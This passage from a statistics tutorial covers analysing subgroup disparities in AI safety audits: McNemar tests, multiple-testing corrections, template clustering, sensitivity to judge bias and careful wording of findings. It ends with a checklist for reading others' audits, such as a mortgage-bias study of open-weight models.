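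- The mid-p version of McNemar's test counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives 0.012 for leaf 4, just below Holm's threshold of 0.0125. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend this version because the exact test is too conservative.
- Merging the role-plays about medicines and fraud would give 49 discordant pairs against 25 and a p-value of 0.0035. With four leaves, Holm's method would reject the merged leaf.

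Because each option has a respectable justification, choosing one after seeing the results is dangerous. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* reports a similar case, in which one difference between two models passed a corrected paired test but missed under a mixed model, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

Fisher's test does not always detect more effects either. Another *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2011) applied it to 7,129 genes in leukaemia patients, and the smallest adjusted p-value was 1.000. The *Rejoinder to "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) replies that Fisher's test is the wrong choice for anyone who expects a few strong effects and many cases with no effect.

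The evaluator had one later opportunity to change the analysis, after seeing the tree and the number of discordant pairs in each leaf but before seeing the pairs' directions. Hsu and colleagues call an analysis "attentive" if the analyst selects the test after examining only information that the null distribution already treats as fixed, which here includes the tree and these counts. The fraud leaf had only 24 discordant pairs, well short of the 88 needed for 80% power at the 1% level with a 2:1 split. After seeing this, the evaluator could validly have merged the leaf with the medicine role-plays or changed from Holm's method to Fisher's.

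If a choice depends on the directions, Heller suggests setting aside part of the sample to make that choice, perhaps 100 of 500 subjects. The evaluator could similarly set aside whole templates.

### Allowing for shared templates

Suppose the evaluator wrote ten requests from each template, and the differences between versions have a correlation of about 0.11 within a template. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.11, or about 2. Each template has a single topic and form, so its requests all fall in the same leaf.

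If b and c are the two discordant counts, the normal approximation with a design effect of 2 is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{2(b+c)}}.$$

For direct questions about medicines, this gives 24/√120 = 2.19. The table also shows the normal approximation without clustering, to separate the effect of the approximation from the effect of the templates.

| Leaf | Exact test | Normal, no clustering | Normal, design effect 2 |
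|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct questions, other topics | 0.318 | 0.264 | 0.327 |
| 2. Direct questions about medicines | 0.0013 | 0.0010 | 0.014 |
| 3. Role-plays, other topics | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.228 |
| 4. Role-plays about medicines | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| 5. Role-plays about fraud | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.124 |

The medicine role-plays now have a p-value above 0.05, so no form of closed testing can reject their null hypothesis. Fisher's test still rejects every intersection that includes direct questions about medicines; the largest p-value among these is 0.033, for leaves 1, 2 and 3 together. Holm's method rejects nothing, because the smallest p-value, 0.014, is above its first threshold of 0.01.

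Since the plan specified Holm's method, the evaluator cannot extend the claim to new requests. The claim about the suite is still valid, because shared templates do not affect it.

### How much hidden bias the finding can withstand

The judge does not see the user's age, but the two responses may still differ in ways that affect its labels. The sensitivity parameter Γ limits how far such a bias may shift the odds in a discordant pair.

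For direct questions about medicines, the bound on the p-value is 0.043 at Γ = 1.4 and reaches 0.05 at about Γ = 1.43. A judge would create that much bias if it recorded failure rates of 7% for one age and 5% for the other when the true rates were equal.

That figure of 1.43 applies to the leaf's own test, so quoting it as the robustness of the audit's finding would be misleading. Holm's method supports the claim only if the bound is at or below 0.01, which holds up to about Γ = 1.19. Recorded failure rates of 5.9% and 5% would be enough to produce this bias. If a check against human labels can only show that Γ is below 1.3, the audit no longer supports the claim, even though the leaf's own test would still be significant.

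### Wording the findings

Suppose that both versions also failed in 30 other pairs among the direct questions about medicines. The failure rates are then 72/900 = 8.0% for the older user and 48/900 = 5.3% for the younger one. The evaluator could write:

> When asked direct questions about medicines in this suite, the model gave unsafe help in 8.0% of cases when the user was described as 75 and in 5.3% when the user was described as 35. The gap is 2.7 percentage points (99% interval 0.5 to 4.9; p = 0.007 after Holm's correction for five subgroups). Stating the higher age therefore increased unsafe help on at least some of these questions. After allowing for shared templates, the evidence is too weak to extend this finding to new questions. A labelling bias of Γ = 1.2 could also explain the gap. The audit does not establish whether age matters in the other four subgroups.

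The phrase "at least some" is necessary because rejecting the null hypothesis does not show that age matters for most of the questions.

The medicine role-plays have the largest estimated gap, 3.2 points, but it would be wrong to list them as a second finding. The evaluator can call them a priority for testing on new prompts and mention that an unplanned analysis with Fisher's test would have rejected their null hypothesis.

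The other three leaves have p-values above 0.05 even without correction, but they do not all justify the same conclusion. The fraud role-plays have the same estimated gap as the direct questions about medicines, 2.7 points, but missed significance because there are only 300 pairs. If the true split of discordant pairs were 2:1, a single test on 24 of them would reach the 5% level only 42% of the time. The interval for role-plays on other topics is also too wide to rule out a gap of 4 points.

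For direct questions on other topics, the interval ends at 1.3 points, but this doesn't certify that the gap is small, because the tree selected this leaf for its low discordance. Certification would require new prompts and a tolerance chosen in advance.

The evaluator also cannot say that the disparity is limited to direct questions about medicines. The older user accounts for 55% to 70% of the discordant pairs in each leaf, and a chi-squared test finds no significant difference among the five shares (p = 0.33). *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* describes a tool from medical research for judging claims that an effect differs between subgroups. Its criteria include whether researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supports it, and whether a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation.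 This audit met none of these criteria. Its plan predicted only that the older user would get more unsafe help, not that the gap would be larger for some topics or prompt forms than for others, and it cited no earlier evidence for such a difference.

In the hospital study, Lee and colleagues describe their tree as an interesting way to divide the data, rather than the true division. But they also write that magnet hospitals had "lower or equivalent mortality in each of the five groups", although a non-significant result is not evidence of equivalence.

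Their practical advice partly departs from the list of rejected hypotheses. They suggest giving three groups priority at magnet hospitals, including patients with heart failure who need simpler surgery, although closed testing found no effect for those patients. If places were short, healthier patients having simpler surgery could go elsewhere, even though the test did find an effect for them. This is reasonable because the estimated difference in death rates was 1.3 percentage points for the patients with heart failure and 0.4 for the healthier patients. A developer could likewise fix the medicine role-plays first, provided the report does not present that decision as a statistical finding.

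### A checklist for someone else's audit

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of mortgage decisions by four open-weight models. Each model received 8,373 real applications in two versions. One version described the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other described a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap between the two versions. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the neighbourhood was mostly White.

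Readers can ask seven questions about an audit like this.

1. **What did the auditors fix in advance?** A dated plan is most useful when the auditors also list their departures from it. *IatroBench* (2026), a study of models that withhold medical help, does this for each hypothesis. One departure affected a result. Under the registered rule, which averaged scores by scenario and excluded empty responses, GPT-5.2 would not have reached significance (p = 0.08).

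2. **What did the search for subgroups see?** If the search used the direction of the differences, the tests need new data or a correction for the search. Agarwal and colleagues divided the applications by five states and three types of neighbourhood. These 15 subgroups do not depend on the models' decisions, so the tests need no correction for a search of the outcomes.

3. **Which claims belong to the family?** Agarwal and colleagues limited the false discovery rate separately for each model, prompt and type of test. With the basic prompt, 41 of the 60 combinations of model and subgroup had a significant gap. This is good evidence that disparities are common, but a reader who picks out one subgroup has no familywise guarantee for it. The software library *evalci* (2026) avoids a related problem by correcting for every comparison it runs, including those the user may not want to report. *The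 Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) does not correct its comparisons between models and calls them descriptive, so readers should treat them as leads for further testing.

4. **Which cases share a source?** In the mortgage audit, applications from the same neighbourhood would normally receive the same replacement neighbourhood. They therefore form a cluster, but the McNemar's tests count them as independent. This matters because the models ran at temperature 0, so the randomness has to come from the choice of applications.

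5. **Did anyone check the judge in each group?** Arawjo asks researchers to report the judge's exact version and prompt, how they sampled cases for human labelling, and how well the judge agreed with people in each condition. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also recommends recording the version of the scoring rules and of the instructions to human annotators. Agarwal and colleagues did not need a judge, because a program could read every decision directly from the model's fixed answer format.

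6. **Does the report include every subgroup?** Agarwal and colleagues describe a model with almost no gap in its decisions, and they warn that two subgroups have only 44 and 57 pairs. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect the limits of their authorisation, gives both discordant counts and an exact p-value for each comparison. It also gives the smallest effect that each comparison could reliably detect, so readers can recognise the ones with too little data.

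7. **How large are the gaps, and how uncertain?** *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reports of fairness results gave no measure of uncertainty at all. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, makes such a measure a minimum requirement. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks which sources of uncertainty the auditors left out. An interval that ignores judge errors or shared templates can be much too narrow. In the invented audit, a design effect of 2 would widen the interval for direct questions about medicines from 0.5–4.9 points to −0.5 to 5.8 points, which includes zero.
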